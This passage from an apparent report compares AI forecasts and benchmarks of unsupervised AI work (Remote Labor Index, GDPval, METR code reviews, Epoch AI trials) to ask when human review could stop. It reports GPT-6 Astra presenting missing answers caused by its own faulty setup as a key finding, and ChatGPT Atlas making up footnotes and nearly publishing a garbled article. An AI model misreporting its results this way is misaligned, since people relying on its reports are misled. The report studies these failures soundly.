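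### Cautious forecasts have failed too

Adding a few years to every forecast may not make it more accurate, because forecasters can also underestimate how fast AI improves. In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

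Her second forecast may turn out worse than her first. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the 24 she predicted in January, but it is based on new, harder tasks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. The February estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved so many of the hardest tasks. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the old set of tasks nearly saturated.

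Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research were more clearly too cautious, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly right. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

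The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo later put the median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers, in late 2029. He then moved it to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Dates that move by more than a year within a few months are a poor basis for deciding when to stop human review, even though it is sensible to revise forecasts when new evidence arrives.

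### The case for AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have large effects, but over decades and with people staying in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the work of turning those methods into products and the time organisations need to adopt them. Factory owners at first gained little from replacing steam engines with electric ones. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and working practices around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, because a tool can do well in its maker's tests and badly in use. They cite a widely used system for predicting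 sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital.

Arithmetic supports them on this point. The lawyer's 50 clean memos proved little, and a firm that wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of an agent's market reports are bad needs to check about 300 reports without finding a bad one. At five reports a month, that takes five years, far longer than any model is likely to stay in use. Firms could pool their results or rely on published tests, but then they would have to trust that other people's reports resemble their own.

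Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without approving every output. Engineers already control powerful machines with audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system can access. As AI does more of the work, Narayanan and Kapoor expect specifying tasks and overseeing AI to become a larger part of people's jobs. Businesses would have reason to keep this control because poorly controlled AI would make too many expensive mistakes.

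This view is harder to refute with a benchmark because it doesn't require AI progress to slow down. Its weakest point is the comparison with factories. An agent can use the same files, email and spreadsheets as the employee it replaces, so an office may have much less to rebuild than a factory did. OpenAI's researchers changed their daily work substantially within a year, but people there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

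In a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until something like strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology. They still disagree about whether strong AGI is coming soon. After METR reported that models remained weaker on a few tasks requiring judgement, Kapoor said in November 2026 that he welcomed the more creative tests, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, and thought much more research was needed, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

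### Often expert, but uneven

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and writes about using AI, holds a position between these camps. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) concludes that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition. He calls it "jagged", meaning expert at some parts of a task and well behind people at others. He no longer sees simple errors or invented facts as the main problem.

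In one test, Mollick asked the model to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors when he checked it himself and with other AI systems. But the first version was joyless, and the second was a childish game in which visitors had to ring bells. The model also gave confident readings of poems without taking into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each fault within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. Mollick admits that some of these faults may have come down to a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted.

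Mollick also asked the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and designed a service to tell equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects, drawing on the public agendas of 201 local governments. He would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before launch, partly because he feared the business would charge customers without giving them something of quality. He thought he could make a real attempt at it with a few hours of human work a week.

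Mollick is an enthusiastic user who chose the handful of projects he reports on, so his results can't show how often the model does well. They do suggest that supervision might still be useful, more for taste than for accuracy. Checking the website's facts turned up no major errors, but a few remarks from someone with taste changed the site completely.

### Where the predictions differ

All three views allow for AI that writes an excellent market report overnight. They differ about what happens next.

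| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | During 2027, a leading AI company would probably rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones | AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | People still direct and oversee AI long after it beats experts in tests | Firms that quickly hand over whole jobs without oversight do better than firms that don't |
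| Mollick's account, if it continues to hold | A little expert feedback greatly improves work that is already accurate | Experts' comments stop making the work better |

The AI Futures Project could be right about what AI can do in 2028 while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how most firms use it. An insurer might keep paying people to check claims that an AI already handles better than they do, because its managers haven't seen enough evidence or its regulator insists. The forecasts are harder to reconcile inside the AI companies, which have the strongest models, know them best and have strong reasons to adopt them quickly. If those companies still need people at the end of 2027 to choose experiments and reject bad results, the reason will probably be that the AI still isn't good enough to work alone, rather than slow adoption.

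## How often does unsupervised AI work match a professional's?

In the main tests published by early December 2026, the best AI systems working alone matched a professional, or met an expert's standard, on about a quarter to three-quarters of tasks. Much of that range exists because the tests cover different work and use different definitions of success.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a client could hire an AI instead of a freelancer. It contains 240 projects, most of them past jobs by freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each comes with a brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The projects include animated advertisements, architectural plans, 3D models of products, audio editing and data analysis. The median time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200, but a few big projects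 raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

Human graders compare the AI's files with the freelancer's. A project counts towards the automation rate only if at least two of three graders decide that the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and that a reasonable client would accept it. The team first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work, particularly in design, could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

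The graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. Nearly all the AI's work failed in 2025, and two graders who each accepted a random 3% of it would still have agreed about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex.

In October 2025, the best of the six agents tested, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Those projects were cheaper than average, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Across all the agents, the successes were mainly in audio, images, report writing and interactive charts. The most common faults were poor quality and missing parts.

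The record score rose slowly at first. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.75% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.17%. Then in July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Some reports from that month put Fable 5's score at 16.1% instead. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. Fable 5 passed 16.1% of those, and would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22.

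The next increase was larger. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and announced it in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an automation rate of 41.3% for the model, or about 99 projects, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor Fable 5.1, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but a client who gave all 240 projects to Fable 5.2 would still have had good reason to reject about 141 of them.

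### Better models, better tools and a poor judge

Some of the rise came from better scaffolds. Agents in the first round had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham. Scale Labs capped spending at $30 a project. By July 2026 the agents had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run.

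The Center for AI Safety also used a second agent as a critic. It opened the finished files, compared them with the brief as a demanding client would, and returned the work for revision until it found nothing more to fix or the budget ran out. The critic was also an AI, so the result still counts as unsupervised. But someone who gave the same model an hour and no critic would probably get worse work.

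Models and scaffolds improved together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. More time and software alone weren't enough for a high score, since Opus 4.5 scored 3.75% with an upgraded scaffold. In the July round, Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with similar tools, but it also had three times the budget.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human graders with an AI judge that opened the files in real applications. It tuned the judge so that its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human graders'. But with newer models, the judge accepted more than twice as many projects as the human graders did: 18.8% versus 8.3% for Opus 4.8, and 17.9% versus 6.3% for GPT-5.5. About two-thirds or more of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted were therefore ones the human graders had rejected.

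In one project, the client wanted floor plans and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. A judge can catch the mismatch only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry, which takes skill with professional software that the agents lack.

In July 2026, this AI judge could not reliably pick out the good projects, so a client could not use it to decide which projects to accept without review and which to hire a freelancer for. But it ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is still useful for tracking progress.

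### Office tasks compared with an expert's

AI does much better on *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of office work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The test covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn field reports into a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

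Other experts in the same occupation then compared AI and human work without labels, spending over an hour on each comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind because Grok's output occasionally included its name. Opus 4.1 was particularly good at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, so the ranking may partly reflect how much the graders cared about appearance.

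By February 2026 the best win-or-tie rate on GDPval had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham. Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work on 60% of tasks and called another 14% ties. Newer models may well do better, but their makers don't always report a GDPval score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, doesn't include one in its launch results.

AI work that loses on GDPval can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. The experts rated about 29% of its work as bad or catastrophic. That includes the roughly 3% they rated catastrophic, a category for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. They judged the AI's work better than the human's in about 23% of cases, and found most of the rest acceptable but weaker.

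### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 1.7% on the other

Two teams tested GPT-5 in 2025 and published their results within weeks of each other. The model had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval but an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

Task length probably explains only a small part of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Remote Labor Index projects take about four times as long on average as GDPval tasks, and AI did win less often on GDPval's longer tasks. But when the Center for AI Safety sorted its own results by length, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. In July 2026, AI still couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which can be quick jobs for a professional, but it finished some digital art and coding work in minutes that would take a person hours.

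The type of file probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and the results are usually text or Office documents. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual and audio work, which AI handles less well. Its graders view everything through a web platform, so the team left out work that is hard to evaluate that way, including back-end programming, one of AI's strengths. Agents on the Linux desktop also had to use less capable substitutes for some of the freelancers' tools, such as Photoshop and Fusion 360, which don't run on Linux.

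GDPval's instructions are also unusually complete. Expert graders rated 89% of the prompts as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. The Remote Labor Index also supplies everything needed for the job, so complete instructions explain less of the gap between the two benchmarks' results than they seem to. Still, a brief for an animation can't describe good work as fully as a brief for a price quote can.

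Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index has stricter grading rules in every case. AI work slightly weaker than the human expert's loses on GDPval, but it can pass on the Remote Labor Index if it satisfies the brief and a client would accept it. Work that beats the expert's wins on GDPval even if it doesn't meet that standard.

GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so weaker work sometimes wins by luck. A majority vote removes much of that luck. If each of three graders has an independent 10% chance of accepting a flawed video, at least two of them will accept it only 2.8% of the time.

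GDPval is therefore more relevant to a company that wants price quotes, and the Remote Labor Index is more relevant to one that wants product animations. Neither benchmark's average score is much help to a company that wants both.

### Short requests and crowded folders

Most GDPval tasks come with one reference file or none, but office workers usually have to find the right file among many. In APEX-Agents, the banking, consulting and law test, each task belongs to a simulated project with an average of 166 files, many of them irrelevant. GPT-5.2 had a win-or-tie rate of 71% on GDPval, but Vidgen and colleagues found that it passed only 23.0% of single attempts on APEX-Agents. The model ran at different effort settings on the two tests. The APEX-Agents tasks take professionals less than two hours, so task length can't explain the lower score.

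Scores on APEX-Agents are low partly because the test is deliberately hard. Experts tried draft tasks on leading models and revised them in response, so the final tasks are probably harder for AI than ordinary work. The grading is also strict, because each task has about four requirements on average and a model must meet all of them to pass. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the best single-attempt score from 24.0% to about 30%.

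GPT-5.2's results varied between attempts even more than Gemini 3 Flash's. It passed 40.0% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 11.0% all eight times. If a bank tries GPT-5.2 once on a task like these and it succeeds, the chance that it would pass that task eight times out of eight is a little under 50% (11.0% divided by the single-attempt pass rate of 23.0%).

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on 50 healthcare tasks and 80 finance tasks, which would take a professional about 15 hours on average. The requests average 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, compared with 337 on GDPval. A typical task comes with around 20 files, some of them irrelevant or out of date.

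In one finance task, a colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out that day. In the files, somebody has entered a share price as rand when it is in South African cents, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. The request contains no hint of this error. As in the espresso report, the calculations can be correct even though the input is badly wrong.

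An attempt passes only if an AI judge finds that it meets all the requirements, typically around 50. In September 2026, the best of 30 model configurations, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. The median configuration passed 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance.

Opus 5.5 would have scored 62.4% and 58.3% if meeting 90% of the requirements were enough. But that lower threshold would let some serious mistakes pass, because all requirements count equally. In the fund task, an agent could find the $26 million error and still recommend sending the reports before anyone corrected it. It could miss only one of the 20 requirements and score 95%, despite answering the colleague's question incorrectly.

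Opus 5.5 missed exactly one requirement in about 13% of healthcare attempts and 9% of finance attempts. A client might have accepted some of that work, so the model's true acceptance rate is probably somewhat higher than its strict score.

### Projects that software can grade

Agents' Last Exam uses software to grade work wherever possible, so it covers mainly professional work with results that can be checked. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 250 experts to turn projects that had taken days or weeks into 1,490 tasks across 55 fields. They don't accept tasks such as "design a role-playing game", which have no clear right answer, but they accept reproducing an existing game because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original.

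In June 2026, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold did best on the 152 public tasks, earning full marks on 24.0%. On the hardest of the three tiers, the average full-pass rate was under 1%, and no configuration fully passed more than one of the 38 tasks. Because that tier contains the hardest workflows, its score is weak evidence of how AI would do on typical work.

The scaffold again affected the results. Claude Opus 4.7 fully passed 20.4% of tasks in Cursor, a coding tool, but 13.2% in Claude Code. The choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice among well-built scaffolds.

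OpenAI reported at launch that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on the same benchmark. This is probably an average score that includes partial credit, so it isn't comparable with the pass rate of about a quarter from three months earlier. OpenAI gives Claude Fable 5 48.7%, whereas Sun and colleagues found that it fully passed only 22.0% of tasks. Fable 5's average score with partial credit in the June results, weighted by the number of tasks in each tier, is about 40%, which is closer to OpenAI's figure. OpenAI may also have used a better setup.

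OpenAI's own results allow a safer comparison. Fable 5 scored 48.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 53.6%, Claude Opus 5 55.5% and GPT-6 Astra 59.3%. This is clear progress, but it doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra finished 59.3% of the projects. In June, GPT-5.5 averaged about 42% but got full marks on only 24.0% of tasks.

### Work that is just good enough

Many everyday tasks don't need excellent work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI meets a lower standard. The MIT team took tasks from a US government database of occupations and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. More than 40 models then did examples of these tasks, and people with experience of the job rated each result from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. A score of 7 means the work is "minimally sufficient" without edits, 8 means average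 quality and 9 means superior.

The preliminary results cover more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings. Models did minimally sufficient work on roughly half to three-quarters of the tasks. For tasks that take people three or four hours, the success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

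AI succeeds much less often when the standard is higher. The study's fitted curves imply that, across all the models, about 59% of results on a four-hour task were at least minimally sufficient, 48% were at least average and 25% were superior. Fortune noted in April 2026 that the success rate for superior work did not exceed 50% at any task length.

Task length made much less difference. Where the success rate was 60%, tasks ten times as long had a rate only 7.6 percentage points lower. This fits the Remote Labor Index better than METR's software tasks, where success falls much more steeply with length. In most occupational groups, Mertens and colleagues couldn't distinguish the effect of length from zero.

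As in Redwood Research's forecast for software, high reliability is slow to reach because the success rate changes only gradually with task length. In the MIT study, the task length AI could handle at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months, close to METR's recent pace for software, but the failure rate took 2.4 to 3.2 years to halve. At that pace, reducing the failure rate from 35% to 1% would take about 12 to 16 years.

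Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 80% to 95% on most of these tasks by 2029, at the minimally sufficient level. They describe this as a fast scenario because it assumes progress continues at its recent rate. But the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen far faster since then. The projection could therefore be too slow, especially if Fable 5.2's gains extend to ordinary office tasks.

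The ratings may also be too high, because raters could judge only the faults they noticed. A market report with the wrong category of espresso machine might well have earned a 7 if the rater missed the error.

### The scores side by side

| Test | Date | Best score | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | November 2026 | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 | Human graders find the work as good as a freelancer's and acceptable to a client |
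| GDPval | February 2026 | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro | An expert prefers the AI's work to another expert's, or calls it a tie |
| Agents' Last Exam, full passes | June 2026 | 24.0%, GPT-5.5 in Codex | The work gets full marks, mostly from software |
| Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI's figure | September 2026 | 59.3%, GPT-6 Astra | Probably an average with partial credit, so not a pass rate |
| APEX-Agents | February 2026 | 30%, Claude Opus 4.6 | An AI judge finds every essential requirement met |
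| DAYJOB | September 2026 | 24.7% in healthcare and 23.9% in finance, Claude Opus 5.5 | An AI judge finds every requirement met |
| MIT study | Models up to the third quarter of 2025 | About 65%, leading models on tasks of three to four hours | Someone experienced in the job thinks a manager would accept the work without edits |

The two highest pass rates come from the tests with the most lenient standards. On GDPval, the AI's work only has to match one other person's, and in the MIT study it only has to be good enough. Top scores are between 24% and 30% on the tests that require the work to meet every item on a list. The dates also matter, because the APEX-Agents and GDPval scores are ten months old and the models in the MIT study are even older.

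Each score is an average, so it also depends on which tasks the test includes. Sun and colleagues found that GDPval covered 16 of their own test's 55 fields and the Remote Labor Index covered 14. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that tests should focus on the fields where the strongest models will matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, rather than aim for broad coverage. On the paper's 206 hard tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3% in late November 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 had 16.4%. Both would have scored higher if their safety filters hadn't blocked some of the work in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment.

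Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on freelance projects and 16.4% on specialist tasks in the same month. A firm deciding what to leave unchecked therefore needs results for its own kind of work rather than these averages.

### Can a test of tasks show that AI can do a job?

Brand and Burnham object that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents are too self-contained to show that AI could take over whole jobs. An agent doesn't need to know the company's strategy, remember what a client disliked last year or notice that two departments want different things. The testers also removed private information, which may make the data simpler. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with near-perfect scores would mainly change how professionals work, with less time spent doing tasks and more spent planning them, delegating them and checking the results, as many programmers already do.

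The Remote Labor Index excludes jobs that involve dealing with clients or working in a team, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at those jobs. GDPval leaves out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people.

Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 finance professionals, consultants and lawyers how they spend their time. Core activities, such as building financial models or drafting contracts, took up 47%, and the rest went on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. The tests cover only core tasks, so an AI that did them all perfectly would have shown that it could do about half the job. Some of the other half might disappear, though, since agents that share files may need fewer meetings than people do.

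The objection is weaker for freelance work, which is often self-contained. A client who orders a 60-second animation doesn't expect the animator to know the company's strategy. For those projects, an automation rate of 41.3% is fairly direct evidence of what AI can do alone.

It also matters less when deciding whether a particular piece of work needs checking. A firm can keep a person in charge of the job and still use AI's reports without reviewing them. But the tests probably overstate how well AI would do on real work, because someone has already decided what to ask for and collected the files. GPT-5 did worse when its GDPval prompts left out context, and real requests often leave out much more.

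Epoch AI has since tested six models on its own work. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

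## Does work that passes a test satisfy an expert reader?

Work that passes a test often doesn't satisfy an expert reader. METR asked people who run open-source software projects to review code that AI models from 2024 and 2025 had written and that had passed automatic tests, and they would have rejected about half of it. Epoch AI's test of its own office work includes models from November 2026. The best of them met about four-fifths of what Epoch AI expects of an employee, but it didn't fully meet the standard on any task.

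### Code that passed the tests but not the reviewers

Open-source projects have maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to merge into the project's code. METR's March 2026 study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems from 12 such projects. The AI gets a description of the problem and the code from before it was solved, and writes a fix. A program checks the fix with tests that came with the original human solution.

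Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 changes written by people that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

Of the 296 AI changes, 265 had passed the automatic tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to find out whether the tests were rejecting good code. This rarely happened. The 31 changes covered 27 problems, and the maintainers judged a fix acceptable for only one of the problems. Far more often, the tests passed code that the maintainers rejected.

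The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the projects had merged all of them. A model that wrote code as good as the human changes would therefore score about 68%, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%. Many of the rejected human changes were probably close to acceptable, because the maintainers rated the human changes, on average, as about 90% of the way to being ready.

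After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points without it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems, while the corrected acceptance rate was only about a third.

The correction is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for merged human code could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score for a model with a raw score of 34% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. But strict reviewing can't explain the whole gap. It could only do so if the maintainers accepted about 40% of merged human code, which is well below the plausible range.

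The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't solve the problem, or had bugs that the tests missed. Some solved it but broke other parts of the project. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Broken code harms anyone who uses it without reading it, while these style problems mostly make the code slower to change later.

The kinds of faults changed as the models improved. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's changes only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Opus 4 failed the tests less often, but maintainers rejected more of its changes for quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly by writing cleaner code. GPT-5 had substantially more trouble with quality than Anthropic's models. It is unclear whether the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate is growing. Across all five models, the acceptance rate rose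 about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

METR gave each model one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. So METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. But a single attempt without feedback is the right way to judge unsupervised work, because nobody will send that work back for revision. The study was lenient in one respect, since METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

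The age of the models matters more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and newer models can do far longer software tasks, so maintainers would now perhaps reject much less than half of the code that passes tests.

### How far the code was from acceptable

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 jobs from two large open-source projects. The jobs had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and the changes averaged over 500 lines of code, compared with about 17 in the later study. The model passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood.

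One job was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in two. The project's 26 tests check the function's output on various texts. A function can pass all of them and still have no documentation, or no tests of its own to detect when a later change breaks it.

Only four of the 15 changes that METR read had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't work properly.

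METR estimated, very roughly by its own account, that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing change ready to merge. The original jobs took 1.3 hours on average, so even code that an expert rejects could save up to two-thirds of the effort. Users get that saving only with supervision, because somebody has to find and fix the faults.

The two projects also have unusually high standards. Their hundreds of contributors need clear documentation to understand one another's code. A script that one analyst will run twice and delete doesn't need that documentation. For that kind of code, the automatic tests may be a better measure of whether the work is good enough than a maintainer's opinion.

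### One researcher tries to hand over his job

Most office work comes with no tests, so an expert has to judge it. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI to do three of his own work tasks, as described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). He picked tasks he expected to be fairly hard for AI, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and asked himself whether he would use the result. He wouldn't have used any of the three results.

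The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code made a website that worked and looked good, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the official version's, and it had no way to compare two scenarios. Someone who had never seen the official version could easily have trusted the new website's graphs.

For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article about how well people had forecast AI progress. Its first draft had no graphs and left out some of the questions in the survey it was describing. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The model fixed some of the faults but introduced others, and he decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch. Nine months later, Mollick needed only a few remarks to get Claude Fable 5.2 to fix its website on Auden's course. Newer models may make better use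 of criticism, though the two projects were very different.

The last task, a clerical one, was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch AI's website, which takes Ho about two hours. The agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the publish button. Clicking it would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

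Ho admits that his grading was subjective, and he knew that he was judging an AI. But he doesn't seem to have been hostile to AI, since he thought there was an even chance that it would become able to do each task between late 2027 and early 2029.

### Epoch AI's staff grade the best models

Epoch AI turned the idea into a larger test in October. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% each (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The scoring rubrics were based on what Epoch AI would look for in an employee's work, and a score of 100% would mean that the task was fine to automate.

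Work that met 65% of the requirements would have been sent back for revision or discarded, whether a person or an AI had done it. Hong and colleagues add that the 65% figure may overstate how close AI is to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled with the harder step of turning one into a runnable experiment.

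GPT-6 Astra made the most instructive mistake. It had to run a pilot experiment, a small trial before a full study, on other AI models. It set the limit on how much text the models could produce too low, so they couldn't return any answer in 22% of the runs. GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models were capable of, although its own set-up had caused them.

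As in the espresso report, the arithmetic was probably right but the conclusion was wrong. A reader would have to ask why so many answers were missing to discover this. Someone who read only the write-up would have learned something false about the models and might have designed the full study around it.

Fable 5.1 had mixed results with charts. Hong and colleagues asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and supplied many examples. Fable 5.1 put too much information in its graph for it to communicate well, while a human designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. But Epoch AI had already dropped a more basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work.

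Dropping the task was reasonable, but if Epoch AI retires each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI can't yet do. The average could then stay at 65% for years while AI took over more of the work. The number of tasks Epoch AI has handed over to AI would be a better measure of progress towards automation.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

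| Round | Model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% |

If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved a great deal between versions and OpenAI's didn't improve at all. Yet Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. A firm that chose between them on that index alone couldn't have known that one was much better at Epoch AI's kind of work.

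None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard. Two Claude models came closest, analyzing a data center as well as a contractor would. That may be good enough for a firm that would otherwise hire a contractor. But firms often check contractors' work more closely than their own employees', so reaching a contractor's level is hardly a reason to stop checking.

On research tasks, Hong found that the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference makes the other faults harder to fix without a person, because a model that can't recognize better human work has no basis for revising its own. It also helps explain why an AI critic may approve work that a client would reject, as the Center for AI Safety's judge did with newer models.

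### Tasks that call for judgement

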